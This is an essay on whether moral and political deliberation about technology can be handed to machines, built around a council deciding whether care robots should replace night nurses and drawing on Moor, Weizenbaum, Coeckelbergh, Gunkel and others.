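# Can moral and political deliberation about technology be delegated to machines?

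## What does it mean to hand a deliberation over to a machine?

Every society that adopts a new technology has to settle moral and political questions about it, such as which uses to allow and who should bear the risks. People have mostly settled these questions by arguing, in families, professions, courts and parliaments. Computers now do part of the work involved in many decisions. Since at least the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about how much of the arguing and judging people could and should hand over to machines.

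Imagine a town council that must decide whether care robots should replace part of the night staff at the nursing home it runs. Night nurses are expensive and hard to find, and a supplier offers robots that would patrol the corridors, help lift fallen residents and call a nurse when something looks wrong.

Deliberation about care robots depends partly on facts, such as how often residents fall at night, how long they wait for help, and how much weight the robot can lift. It also depends on forecasts, such as whether higher wages would attract more nurses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* warns that the usual argument for care robots relies on two doubtful forecasts, that people will need more care as they live longer and that the caring professions cannot attract more people.

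The framing of the question also limits which options are considered. "Should robots replace part of the night staff?" leaves out the option of buying robots and keeping every nurse. Nor does it distinguish between machines that help carers with lifting, machines that let patients do something for themselves (such as a robotic arm for eating) and machines that keep patients company, such as the robot seal Paro.

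Once the council has the facts and has agreed on the question, it still has to weigh safety against companionship and cost. A robot might reach a fallen resident sooner than a nurse with thirty rooms to watch, but a resident awake at three in the morning may want a person to talk to. The council can't work out from response times how many minutes of faster help are worth an hour of companionship. It then votes, and its decision binds people who argued against it, including nurses who lose their shifts and residents who have nowhere else to live.

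### The terms

The council's problem falls within robot ethics, the study of the moral questions that arise from making and using robots, including how robots affect human life. In *Roboethics*, Veruggio and Operto (2006) studied the ethics of the people who design, manufacture and use robots, and left aside any ethics of the robots' own. Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Robot Ethics*, likewise holds that the field's questions concern humans as well as robots. Barrow (2023), in a review of that book under the same title, notes that its chapter on health care moves from whether robot nurses can give good care to what good care is, two questions the council will find hard to answer separately.

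Machine ethics, by contrast, is the project of building machines that themselves follow or work out moral standards. An engineer who wants the night robot to respond acceptably when a resident refuses help is working on machine ethics. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people have used the name "robot ethics" for both. Veruggio (2012), in *Roboethics*, counted at least three meanings of the term, from the philosophical study of ethical issues to a morality that robots would choose for themselves.

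Machine ethics aims to build what is often called an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, reserve the term for machines that reason morally about a situation without direct human input at the time. They also argue that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. They compare such a machine to a therapy dog in a home for the elderly. Trainers make sure the dog is safe and reliable, but nobody demands that it reason about ethics. Similarly, a sensor that stops a lifting robot from crushing a hand makes the robot safer by design, without any moral reasoning on its part.

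Deliberation means weighing reasons, alone or with others, to settle what to do or what to value. Xiromeriti (2025) argues in *What is Collective Deliberation?* that it begins when several answers are permissible and no objective method picks one. A group that wants to know when the train from Paris reaches Lyon only has to look up the time. In another of her examples, the members of a municipality share a plan to build a public gym. They deliberate about the site and the funds, but as long as the plan stands, it excludes arguments for a department store. Whoever sets the plan has therefore settled much before anyone argues, which is a reason to count the framing of the question as part of the deliberation.

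The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* treats deliberation as a process that comes before a decision and aims at mutual understanding, separate from polls and votes. A council could in principle delegate its deliberation to a machine and keep its vote. It could also deliberate for weeks and then use a formula to make the choice.

Delegation, finally, means giving another person or a system all or part of the task of deciding in one's place. Research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, often uses a less demanding definition. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), for example, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to perform tasks on the user's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero treat delegation as more than dividing a job into parts, because it assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who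 answers for the result. This more demanding definition suits the council better. A council that uses a spreadsheet to add up wages has handed over some arithmetic but no authority.

### Deciding, and having the power to decide

The philosopher James Moor (1979) drew two distinctions in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* that separate most of the possible meanings of "letting the machine decide."

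Making a decision has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a person decides by selecting an option, however the selection comes about, so someone who picks a card for a magician has made a decision. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating and evaluating the possible courses of action beforehand, as a checkers player does.

Moor used Arthur Samuel's checkers program to answer the objection that computers decide only as a tossed coin does. No known algorithm guaranteed a win or a draw, and searching every line of play, some 10^40 choices, would have taken longer than the age of the universe. So the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms stood for features of the board. It played many games, some against itself, and adjusted the weights of the terms as it learned which features mattered. It played poorly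 at first but eventually beat a champion. Moor also addressed the objection that real deciding must be conscious, answering that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

Samuel's program shows that a machine can evaluate options in a game whose rules define winning. The program could use its wins and losses to correct its weights. The council can't do this because it has no final score from which to learn that it has put too little weight on company.

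Moor also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the authority to make them, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Some critics had argued that computers never decide anything, since people merely use them to decide. Moor thought that this confused ability with power. Citizens also use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. People can likewise give a computer authority over a matter, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

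Power over an outcome and the ability to evaluate the options can occur separately. If the council drew one of three staffing plans out of a hat, the draw would have power over the outcome but no ability to evaluate anything. If a program studied the home's records for a month and recommended a plan that the council was free to reject, it would have some ability to evaluate the options but no power over the outcome. Moor also described a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer only identified the 20 percent of employees with the least seniority. The same thing could easily happen at the nursing home if councillors settled on four fewer night nurses, software worked out which four, and the letters of dismissal referred to a decision by the system.

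### Five degrees of delegation

Five arrangements worth distinguishing lie between keeping a decision and giving it away, and they differ in how much they leave people to do.

The most modest way to hand over a deliberation is to have the machine supply information. A system in the home might log falls, time the nurses' responses and estimate how both would change with a smaller night staff. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a real system like this: Corti listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech, and shows the result to the operator, who remains in charge. The councillors would still weigh the considerations themselves, but they would rely on information that somebody had selected. Sensors detect falls more easily than loneliness, and a long report on falls can bias a debate before it starts.

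A machine can also give advice. It might recommend, with reasons, that the home keep two nurses on each floor and lease robots only for lifting. MYCIN, a medical program that Moor discusses, did this for doctors treating bacterial infections. It prompted them for laboratory results and allergies, applied more than 200 if-then rules, and recommended a therapy. It could also show why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, so doctors could check its reasoning. A council that takes advice still makes the choice but hands over the first round of weighing, because any recommendation already contains some balance between safety, companionship and cost.

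An AI mediator is a system that helps people find a shared position, and the participants still do the weighing themselves. Nurses, residents and families would each write down what they want. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in words, would draft a statement that most of them might accept and redraft it after their objections. The machine controls the wording, which can matter a lot. If the nurses wrote that robots must not replace them and the draft describes robots as "supporting" them, the group's position has changed without anyone having argued for the change.

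An AI representative goes further and takes part in the deliberation in place of an absent person. Some residents have dementia and others are too ill to attend. A system with access to a resident's letters, care records and earlier remarks could answer when a councillor asks whether she would mind a robot at her bedside. But on Xiromeriti's account, deliberation requires each participant to respond to the others' reasons. The resident might have changed her mind after hearing what a night nurse costs or hearing a neighbour describe a fall, and the system would have to predict whether she would have.

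In the fullest form of delegation, the machine decides. The council might let a program set the night staffing every quarter and require the manager to carry out the result. The program would then have power in Moor's sense, but not the responsibility that a human official with that power would have. Moor held that computers which are not persons may cause an outcome but are neither legally nor morally responsible for it, and noted that nobody can sue one. So the family of a resident who lay on the floor until morning would have to turn to the council, the home or the supplier.

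A machine can have more influence over a decision than the formal arrangements suggest. Moor feared that users would accept a computer's word too uncritically, and a council that has approved thirty recommendations in a row without reading the reasons for them has in effect let the system decide. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in experience or rank wide enough to impede communication. They apply it to AI agents that tend not to challenge instructions, but lay councillors could also hesitate to challenge an expert system.

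The same authors list features of a task that affect how freely it should be delegated, including how easily someone can verify the result, how far its effects can be undone, and how much success is a matter of preference. They think highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify the values. The staffing decision is awkward to delegate on all these counts because its success depends partly on what people care about, much of the effect on residents is hard to measure, and nurses who have left may not come back if the robots don't work well.

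### Can it, would it do it well, and may it?

People who argue about delegation often conflate three questions: whether a machine can deliberate at all, whether it would do so well, and whether it should be allowed to.

Even if the supplier's program can produce a complete staffing plan, with reasons, in a minute, that shows very little about the plan's quality. Moor held that a computer's competence has to be judged on evidence, and that the right kind of evidence depends on the decision. When the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, a record of picking winners is enough, even if the bettor has no theory of horses. When the standards are fuzzy, as in a professor's grading, an evaluator has to look at the justifications. Moor's example of a program that decides under fuzzy standards is MYCIN. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent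 of cases. That record could not be completely clear, because even experts sometimes disagree about the right therapy, but a doctor could also check the program's reasons. The council could check its program's predictions of falls against what happens over a few months. But to evaluate how the program weighs company against cost, councillors would have to read its reasons and judge whether they are good, which would take them back into the deliberation they hoped to hand over.

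Even if the program does well there too, and nurses, families and councillors all admire its plans, it has no right to impose them. The most experienced nurse in the home may judge better than any councillor, but that doesn't give her a vote on the council. Legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, is separate from the quality of those decisions. Moor would have let competent computers decide a great deal, but not basic values, the goals and priorities by which people judge their other goals and decisions.

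Establishing that delegation is permitted does not settle the remaining questions. The council might have full legal authority to let a program set the rota and still install a bad one. It might also resolve, with every resident's consent, that an AI representative will speak for those who cannot attend, but the resolution could not provide the system with knowledge of what a woman with advanced dementia would want.

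Even if machines can weigh moral reasons, it remains open whether they do so well and whether they should be allowed to. If they cannot weigh moral reasons at all, they cannot weigh them well, and there would be nothing to permit. But this inability may rule out one degree of delegation and not another. A program that has no grasp of what company means to a lonely resident might still count falls accurately, and the council could have good reason to use it only for that.

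## Is robot ethics about robots or about people?

Nearly everything the council has to weigh concerns people, such as residents who lie awake and nurses who need their wages. Some philosophers think robot ethics in general is also about people. Whether this implies that only people can answer its questions depends on what "about people" means, and writers on robots have meant several things by it. If it does imply that, the council no longer needs to ask how much of its deliberation to hand over to machines.

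### Two origins

Capurro (2011), in *The Quest for Roboethics*, credits the engineer Gianmarco Veruggio with coining the word "roboethics." According to Veruggio and Fiorella Operto (2006), the field began with roboticists who felt responsible for what they were making, sought out scholars in the humanities, and produced a "Roboethics Roadmap." ETHICBOTS, a European Union project that ran from 2005 to 2008, studied threats to human identity, discrimination, emotional bonds between people and machines, and responsibility for unintended acts of war. In *Ethics and Robotics*, his contribution to that project, Capurro also asked who develops robots and for whose benefit.

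Machine ethics began in computer science. Gunkel's *The Rights of Machines* traces it to a 2004 conference paper by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. Computer ethics had studied what people do to one another with computers, and the three researchers wanted to study how machines behave towards their users and other machines. They reasoned that a calculator has almost no ethical impact and that a human operator supervises the robots on a car assembly line. Machines that work with less supervision have to behave acceptably without someone there to correct them. The Andersons tested their ideas on health care prototypes, and Susan Leigh Anderson considered it an advantage that they didn't have to decide the moral status of the machine itself. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who also wrote on how to build moral machines, saw that they might have to consider its status anyway,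 and asked whether it would be right to build a robot that could feel pain.

Capurro distinguishes the two projects by noting that "the ethics of robots" can mean either people's ethical thinking about robots or ethical thinking done by robots. He judges that questions about how people and robots interact are less ambitious in theory than creating moral machines but more important in practice.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose 2006 essay Capurro includes in his survey, preferred to keep the projects together. He argued that a robot ethic should cover the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. His practical aim was to prevent robots from doing harm and people from escaping responsibility for it. The night robot shows why this is sensible. What it does when a resident refuses help depends on its programming,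 but the council also has to decide whether to buy a machine with that programming and who will answer for it.

### Robots as mirrors

In *Robot Ethics*, Mark Coeckelbergh argues at length that questions about robots are questions about people. He begins by setting science fiction aside. "The robots are not coming; they are already here," he writes, and the trouble they cause is mostly mundane. A robot may take someone's job, deceive a user into thinking it is a person, or crash while serving as a taxi.

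Engineers can define a robot as an autonomous machine that senses its surroundings, computes and acts. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *La ética de los robots*, the Spanish edition of the book, considers such technical definitions necessary but insufficient. If people treat a robot as a pet, the word "machine" no longer fully describes what it means to them. Designers also work from assumptions about the people they design for, and one of his examples is the assumption that old people are like children. A night robot that spoke to residents in a sing-song voice would treat every one of them that way.

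People put so much of themselves into robots that they can use robots to study themselves. Scientists build robots to test models of human beings, and philosophers use them to think about what it means to be human. Coeckelbergh first planned to call the book *Robotic Mirrors*. He writes that asking about robots is always also asking about human beings and their morality, practices and institutions.

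The later chapters apply this claim to different kinds of robot in turn. According to Barrow's summary, a chapter on industrial robots leads to questions about universal basic income and what makes work meaningful, one on home companions leads to the question of whether simulated care can amount to human care, and one on armed drones leads to the question of what makes any war just.

Coeckelbergh's chapter on self-driving cars moves from what a car should do to how companies, users and officials should share blame. He describes the Moral Machine, an online platform that collected millions of answers about whom a car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Respondents in Japan and China were less inclined to favour the young over the old than those in Britain and the United States. He doubts that such dilemmas are the best way to think about these cars, since they rarely occur in traffic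 and real choices are seldom binary. He also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 with an operator on board. The car could not take responsibility, but Uber, Volvo, the operator, the pedestrian and the regulators who had allowed the test could all bear some of it. Ollé (2024), reviewing the book, quotes Coeckelbergh's view that it would be highly irresponsible not to hold humans responsible for what such limited and sometimes comically clumsy artefacts do.

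According to getAbstract's summary of the book, the real question is what kind of future people want for their children. The council's members would recognise this, since they cannot say whether a robot should take over a corridor at night until they have some idea of how they would want to grow old.

The argument shows that people cannot settle these questions by studying robots alone, but not that the questions concern people alone. People learn a good deal about themselves from a debate about factory farming, for example, but the debate is still about pigs. Coeckelbergh's own wording is consistent with this, since he says that asking about robots is *also* asking about humans, and one of his chapters considers whether people could have moral obligations to robots.

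### Beyond the human

In his last chapter, Coeckelbergh grows dissatisfied with treating robots as a mirror for people. As Barrow reports his reasoning, people who compare themselves with robots tend to define themselves by what they are not, whether machines or animals. The comparison then becomes a contest in which people defend the human against the machine, especially in the West, where they see being human as a special status. They insist that robots must not take human jobs, or that robots are only human tools.

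Coeckelbergh considers two responses. Transhumanists accept that humans are a type of robot and that robots will eventually supersede them. Posthumanists accept cooperation between humans and robots, and mixtures of the two. He finds both inadequate and proposes to treat robot ethics as an environmental ethics. In the weak version, engineers should make robots environmentally friendly. In the strong version, which he favours, the question is what robotics as a whole should aim for, and his answer is ecological sustainability. People would then have to ask which robots to make, if any, and for what purpose.

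Barrow doubts that the strong and weak versions differ, since anyone who asked which robots to pursue for the sake of sustainability would end up making environmentally friendly ones. Even if so, a robot could satisfy the weak version without satisfying the strong one. An engineer could build a robot from recycled parts, run it on solar power, and send it to drill for oil. That robot might satisfy the weak version, but it would plainly fail the strong one. Applying the strong version might also lead the council to buy no robots, however efficient their motors.

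Barrow's second objection is harder to answer. Coeckelbergh asks which artificial creatures "we need, if we need them at all," now that the environment is in such trouble. Barrow asks who "we" are. If the point is to serve human needs by looking after the environment, Coeckelbergh has not gone beyond the human.

The "we" in that sentence could be the people who ask the question or the beings for whose sake they ask it. Only people can at present hold a meeting about a wetland, but they can hold it for the wetland's sake. So an ethics can go beyond human interests even if only humans ask its questions. Coeckelbergh's word "need" is harder to reconcile with such an ethics, because it suggests that human needs also set the standard. Barrow is right that Coeckelbergh has to say whether they do.

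### Whose welfare?

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, a researcher in human-centred design, argue in *Robot Rights?* (2020) that robot ethics should centre on humans. When critics call this position anthropocentric, Birhane and van Dijk reply that they intend it to be.

"Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead" argues that robots are not the kind of thing that can be granted or refused rights. The argument draws on a philosophical tradition that understands human beings through their living bodies and shared practices, not as information processors. On this view, things get their meaning from what people do with them. A park bench means something different to a skateboarder than to a homeless person, and a blind person's cane becomes an extension of the body. A robot is also a thing people use, which makes it more like the cane than the person holding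 it.

For the same reason, they reject the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's proposal that people should treat robots as slaves, because a slave is a human being whom others treat as less than human. They illustrate the point with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were hurting a man who was actually an actor. Some had nightmares afterwards, and one checked the death notices in a newspaper. The participants were harmed, although the actor was not. Similarly, people who get used to playing slave owner with a robot may harm themselves or their society, but they do the machine no injustice.

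Birhane and van Dijk also object to the debate itself, which they think distracts from the people existing systems harm. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user, was trapped on a road because a delivery robot was blocking the ramp to the pavement. To discuss whether the robot has a right to be there, they write, "is like protecting the gun instead of the victim." They also mention vacuum cleaners that map people's homes and the poorly paid workers who label images so that cars can recognise pedestrians. In *A Misdirected Application Of AI Ethics*, an essay version of their argument, they add that rights for robots would let technology companies avoid responsibility for what their products do.

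Ackerman's case supports Birhane and van Dijk well on this last point, because a dispute about the robot's rights would have drawn attention away from the company that put it on the pavement. Their general claim that debate about robot rights distracts from harms to people has weaker support. They document the harms but do not show that philosophers who stopped writing about robot rights would turn to the wages of image labellers. Even if the claim is true, it is only a reason to address those harms first, and the question of robot rights may still have an answer.

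Those who put human welfare first still have to say what it includes. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no short list is enough. One of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles is that AI systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Tasioulas asks why it leaves out charity or respect for the natural environment. He sees no reason to assume that anything less than "the entire range of human values" is relevant to robots. He also does not think that human rights law can supply the list, because people have to judge laws by more basic ethical standards too.

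His inclusion of the natural environment shows that "human values" can mean either values that concern the good of human beings or values that human beings hold. Respect for a wetland is a human value only in the second sense.

Tasioulas also warns against replacing values with beliefs about values. In research he cites, most people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of bystanders, but most would prefer to ride in a car that always saves its passengers. Counting opinions does not show which answer is right. He thinks that identifying ethical standards by crowd-sourcing will turn ethics into "a branch of the public relations industry." If the council had a program tally the views of everyone in the nursing home, the council would have a useful measure of opinion, but its members would still have to deliberate.

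### The case for robots as a subject

Gunkel thinks the moral standing of machines is a real question. His main example is care robots, which will share people's homes and help with feeding and bathing. Philosophers have usually decided who counts morally by choosing a property, such as reason, consciousness or the capacity to suffer, and then checking who has it. Gunkel objects that they have never agreed on the property, and that most of the candidates are inner states nobody can observe directly in another being. Simroid, a robot for training dentists, cries out when a student "hurts" it. Gunkel argues that nobody can be certain what goes on inside any being that appears to suffer, whether it is a machine, a dog or a friend.

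The comparison exaggerates the doubt about whether dogs feel pain. People who believe they do can point to a dog's nerves and evolutionary history as well as its yelp, whereas for Simroid they could point only to the yelp. But Gunkel needs only the weaker claim that looking for inner properties will leave some cases open, even if there is more doubt about Simroid than about a dog.

His alternative draws heavily on Coeckelbergh, who thus contributes to both sides of this dispute. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) describe a relational approach, in which moral standing depends on interactions, relationships and context. Gunkel finds support for it in an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues. People worked on a task with a simple robot and then had to switch it off and wipe its memory. The robot begged them not to, and they hesitated considerably. The experiment is good evidence of how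 people respond to machines, but it does not establish what they owe the robot, because people can respond to something as if it mattered morally and be wrong.

Gunkel accepts that his approach is a form of relativism, by which he means that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. Birhane and van Dijk object that on Coeckelbergh's version, seeing a robot as a mere machine is no more valid than seeing it as an intelligent other. They also object to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's historical comparison, in which robots might follow slaves and women into the moral community. They argue that slaves and women were wronged because others used them as instruments, whereas a robot is an instrument, and that listing these people alongside robots degrades them.

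Birhane and van Dijk's reply is serious, but it still answers Gunkel's question. To deny robots moral standing, they have to argue about what robots are, so they too accept that reasons are relevant to the question. Even if their answer is right, Gunkel is still right that refusing machines moral standing is also a decision.

Machine ethicists have a separate reason for saying that robot ethics is about robots. Once a machine acts without supervision, its designers have to settle in advance how it will treat people. Tasioulas uses the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, to show how soon this requires moral judgement. If a robot bodyguard injures an assassin while protecting an innocent person, it damages the assassin's interests, but does it wrong him? Even if designers leave the question open, their machine will either intervene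 or not. Tasioulas adds that designers need not wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of morality, since people with different theories can accept a common core of basic standards.

Gunkel replies that machine ethics departs less from human-centred ethics than it seems to, because people design the machines' behaviour to protect other people. He is probably right, and this narrows the dispute. Machine ethicists can agree with Coeckelbergh that their work matters because of human interests, and still insist that part of it concerns the machine.

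### Does it follow that only people can deliberate about it?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that those who put people first are entirely right, and that every question in robot ethics is at bottom a question about human values. Someone who wants to keep machines out of the deliberation might then argue as follows:

1. Robot ethics concerns human values.
2. Therefore, only human beings can deliberate about it.

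In his introduction, Coeckelbergh asserts something like the premise without drawing this conclusion. He also distinguishes the objects of ethics, towards whom someone acts well or badly, from its subjects, who act and judge. This distinction helps show what is wrong with the argument, which gives no reason to move from a premise about whose good is at stake to a conclusion about who is able to judge.

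People often reason well about a good that is not their own. A vet can work out what is best for a dog without having lived as one, though the dog could not work out what is best for her. A doctor of forty advises patients who are ninety and dying. Most of the councillors have never spent a night in the nursing home, yet nobody thinks this makes them incapable of deliberating about its residents. If Coeckelbergh's environmental ethics is possible, people can also deliberate about the good of rivers and forests. Having a good of one's own also does not make one fit to deliberate. If a future robot could suffer, people would have to take its suffering into account, but that would not qualify the robot to sit on the council.

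The argument therefore needs a further premise, and the most promising is that a being must share human life to understand human values. Every outsider in these examples is human, so the premise would admit all of them and exclude machines. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Birhane and van Dijk quote, held that no computer can "confront genuine human problems in human terms." Tasioulas draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, who holds that people can interpret one another partly because they share an animal nature. Tasioulas also reports the view that feelings such as guilt and empathy help people notice what matters in a situation, and that beings without a human consciousness and way of life may be unable to have these feelings.

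Adding this premise makes the argument valid, but the conclusion now depends on a claim about what machines can grasp, which the observation that robot ethics is about people does not support. The vet also casts doubt on the premise, since she understands a dog's good without living a dog's life. Still, a resident's wish for company may well be harder to understand from outside than a dog's need for exercise. For Tasioulas, the prospects for machines as moral experts depend on what morality requires. They may seem bright if morality comes down to one general principle and a great deal of calculation, as on a utilitarian view, but they look bleak if it requires judgement in context, guided by many emotions and values.

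Another possible premise is that Coeckelbergh's closing question, "What future do we want?", calls for a choice, and no one can make another person's choice for them. A friend might see before Anna does that she should leave her job, but the friend cannot make that decision for her. Gunkel says something similar about moral standing when he calls ethics a matter of "decision and not discovery." On this reading, a machine could not choose a community's future for it, but it could do much of the reasoning, as Anna's friend did. If Tasioulas is right that values differ from widespread beliefs about them, the community can also choose badly, so it has a reason to listen to anyone who reasons well.

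A third premise would be that people lose something when no human makes the decision. Tasioulas describes job seekers whom software rejects for months without anyone reading their applications. They may find this alienating even if the software selects as well as a recruiter would. He also thinks that an offender can hope for mercy from a judge, who may choose the lighter of two reasonable sentences, in a way that nobody can from a program. These losses can occur even when the machine decides well, so they cannot show that it is unable to deliberate. Tasioulas also says that they matter more in some cases than in others, and that they may be negligible in cancer diagnosis.

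Birhane and van Dijk add a related warning that people who outsource their thinking and decisions to machines may lose some of their own power to act and take responsibility. But they also see machines as part of how people think, and describe AI systems as "things we use to think with." A council that consults a program about its night staff would be thinking with a tool, much as a blind person walks with a cane. Their warning would apply once the councillors let the program do the thinking for them.

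## Are there questions that machines should never decide?

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people should not give computers certain tasks, however well the computers performed them. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that a computer could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some might even be correct. He objected that the computer would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept." If he is right, the town council can't decide whether to let a program plan night staffing just by checking how good its plans are.

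According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum's central distinction is between deciding, which is computation that someone could program, and choosing, which takes judgement. On this view, computers can decide, but they will always lack compassion and wisdom. Weizenbaum had read Hannah Arendt on government officials who prided themselves on being rational and who calculated instead of judging. He also knew how little it takes to make a program look wise. At MIT in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, played a psychotherapist by searching the user's sentence for keywords and turning part of it back into a question. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program.

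His argument, as Moor reports it, is that a computer is an outsider to human affairs, as a person can be to another culture, and that outsiders judge on grounds that don't fit the setting. Moor replies that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for a bacterial infection even though it never catches one.

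Moor also asks what Weizenbaum means by "bases." The word could refer to the machine's internal workings or to the justifications it offers, and Moor finds no proof that either must be unacceptable. A computer might defend a judicial sentence with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. People could then evaluate that defence as they would a judge's.

This counts against the claim that a machine's grounds must always be bad, but the reasons offered for a decision can differ from the ones that produced it. MYCIN, the medical program, explained its advice by citing the rules it had applied. Another program might sentence a man because he lives near many past offenders, then attach a well-argued essay on justice. He would have good reason to object, even if a wise judge would have given him the same sentence. A justification therefore counts in a machine's favour only if it is connected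 to how the machine reached the decision. Weizenbaum raised a related worry in 1972, that if no human is responsible for "what the machine says," nobody has a basis on which to challenge it.

Weizenbaum sometimes relied on revulsion instead of argument. He called it "a monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that people cannot tell a computer. In an earlier article he rejected projects that he said ought to disgust every civilized person, such as a proposal to couple an animal's brain to a computer. Downes finds that article's case for limits on science eloquent but its criteria weaker. Disgust can alert people to a wrong, but people have also felt it at harmless things, so those who object to a computer judge still have to explain what is wrong with it.

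### Moor's limit

In 1979, Moor thought that nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that in the "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded that significant further progress was extremely unlikely. Moor thought the evidence supported neither view. A program called DENDRAL was expert, even compared with the best chemists, at identifying the structure of certain families of molecules, but it performed like a novice or worse in most of chemistry. Mathematical limits don't settle the question, because although no computer can work out for every possible program whether it will ever stop running, people don't seem able to do this either. So people have to test computers' competence separately for each kind of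 decision.

Moor considers three possible rules for which decisions computers should never make, even if they are competent to make them. One is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. For example, a computer could competently tell a man which shoe to put on first, but his life would be worse for it. However, people might also want to make medical decisions that a computer could make far better. Moor thinks that saving many lives by letting the computer decide can outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding.

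Another rule forbids computers from making decisions that people can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are certain kinds of factory work and long space flights, which can be so boring or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make people do them.

The rule he finds most reasonable is that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. But he imagines a counterexample, a society in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year. Computers drive far more safely, but the accident rate rises sharply whenever people override them. He thinks there would then be a persuasive case for letting the computers drive and preventing people from overriding them.

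This last example gives a good reason to stop a frightened passenger from grabbing the wheel, but no reason to stop a parliament from withdrawing the cars next year. It is therefore compatible with a rule against machine decisions that *nobody* could ever reverse.

Moor concludes that people should treat computer decision making as an instrument and ask whether it serves their goals and values better than the alternatives. For the same reason, the only decision he would permanently prohibit computers from making is what people's basic goals and values should be, including the priorities among them. His examples of basic values include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. By definition, people have no further goals by which to judge basic ones. Since people want computers to work for human ends, they should not let computers change those ends, for instance by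 promoting computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. Moor thinks this would still leave computers plenty to decide, because people rarely change their basic values.

The lack of a further standard is an odd reason to exclude only machines from the choice, because people lack one too. If nobody can check a choice of basic values, nobody can show that people choose them better than a machine would. But it also follows that a machine could never earn this authority by proving its competence, as Moor requires. The rest of his case has to depend on the claim that the ends are *ours*. A resident may put her privacy above her safety, for example, and these priorities are hers to set even if a program would set them more sensibly.

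Moor's test also has trouble with decisions whose value lies partly in who makes them. *Computers in control* (Kuflik, 1999) gives the examples of choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. A program might pick a gift that the friend likes better, but the friend would not get a gift that someone had thought about. Kuflik uses such cases to test any view on which only outcomes matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some ethical considerations are not about consequences. Moor could reply that making their own choices may be one of people's basic values, as his shoe example suggests, and that losing such choices counts as a bad result. I think he should, but then nobody can apply his test by counting lives saved.

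### Can people keep goals and leave means to the machine?

The council might try to respect Moor's limit by dividing the work. Councillors would set the goal of keeping residents safe, and a program would find the night rota that best achieves it.

Suppose that with the present staff residents have 60 falls a year. With robots they would have 40, but they would also lose 3,000 hours of company at night, or 150 hours for each fall prevented. The program can't recommend either plan without putting some limit on how much company a prevented fall is worth. If it recommends the robots, it has treated a prevented fall as worth at least 150 hours of company, and if it recommends the nurses, at most 150 hours.

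The problem remains even if the program's designers never mention company. A program that scores rotas only by falls gives company a weight of zero, so it would rank a rota that prevented one more fall higher even if that rota left every resident alone every night. The ranking would therefore settle how much loneliness to accept in exchange for safety, although the council asked only for safety.

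Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects to Moor's limit on similar grounds. She argues that we cannot keep computers from choosing human values and goals, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision making. The nursing home example supports her argument, at least where a program has to trade one value against another. Moor reserved both basic values and the priorities among them for people. If those priorities include the exchange rate between falls and company, his limit rules out far more than he thought, since any decision that trades safety against comfort, cost or freedom requires such a rate.

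Moor could reply that the councillors can choose the exchange rate themselves and let the program apply it. If they set the value of a prevented fall at 100 hours of company, the program would recommend the nurses, and a councillor could trace the recommendation back to that number. This improves on a program with a hidden rate. But under a single rate all falls count the same, and so do all hours, although a fall that breaks a hip is much worse than one that bruises a knee, and an hour with a nurse matters more to a resident who has no visitors. The councillors would have to add a weight for each difference they thought of, and the program would still have to handle the differences they missed.

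They would also have to say what they mean by safety. The philosopher Martin Peterson told Texas A&M University (2025) that people cannot get AI to do what they want unless they define terms such as "bias," "fairness" and "safety" very clearly. A resident who never falls because she no longer dares to leave her bed would count as safe under one definition but not under another, and the program's rota could depend on which one it uses.

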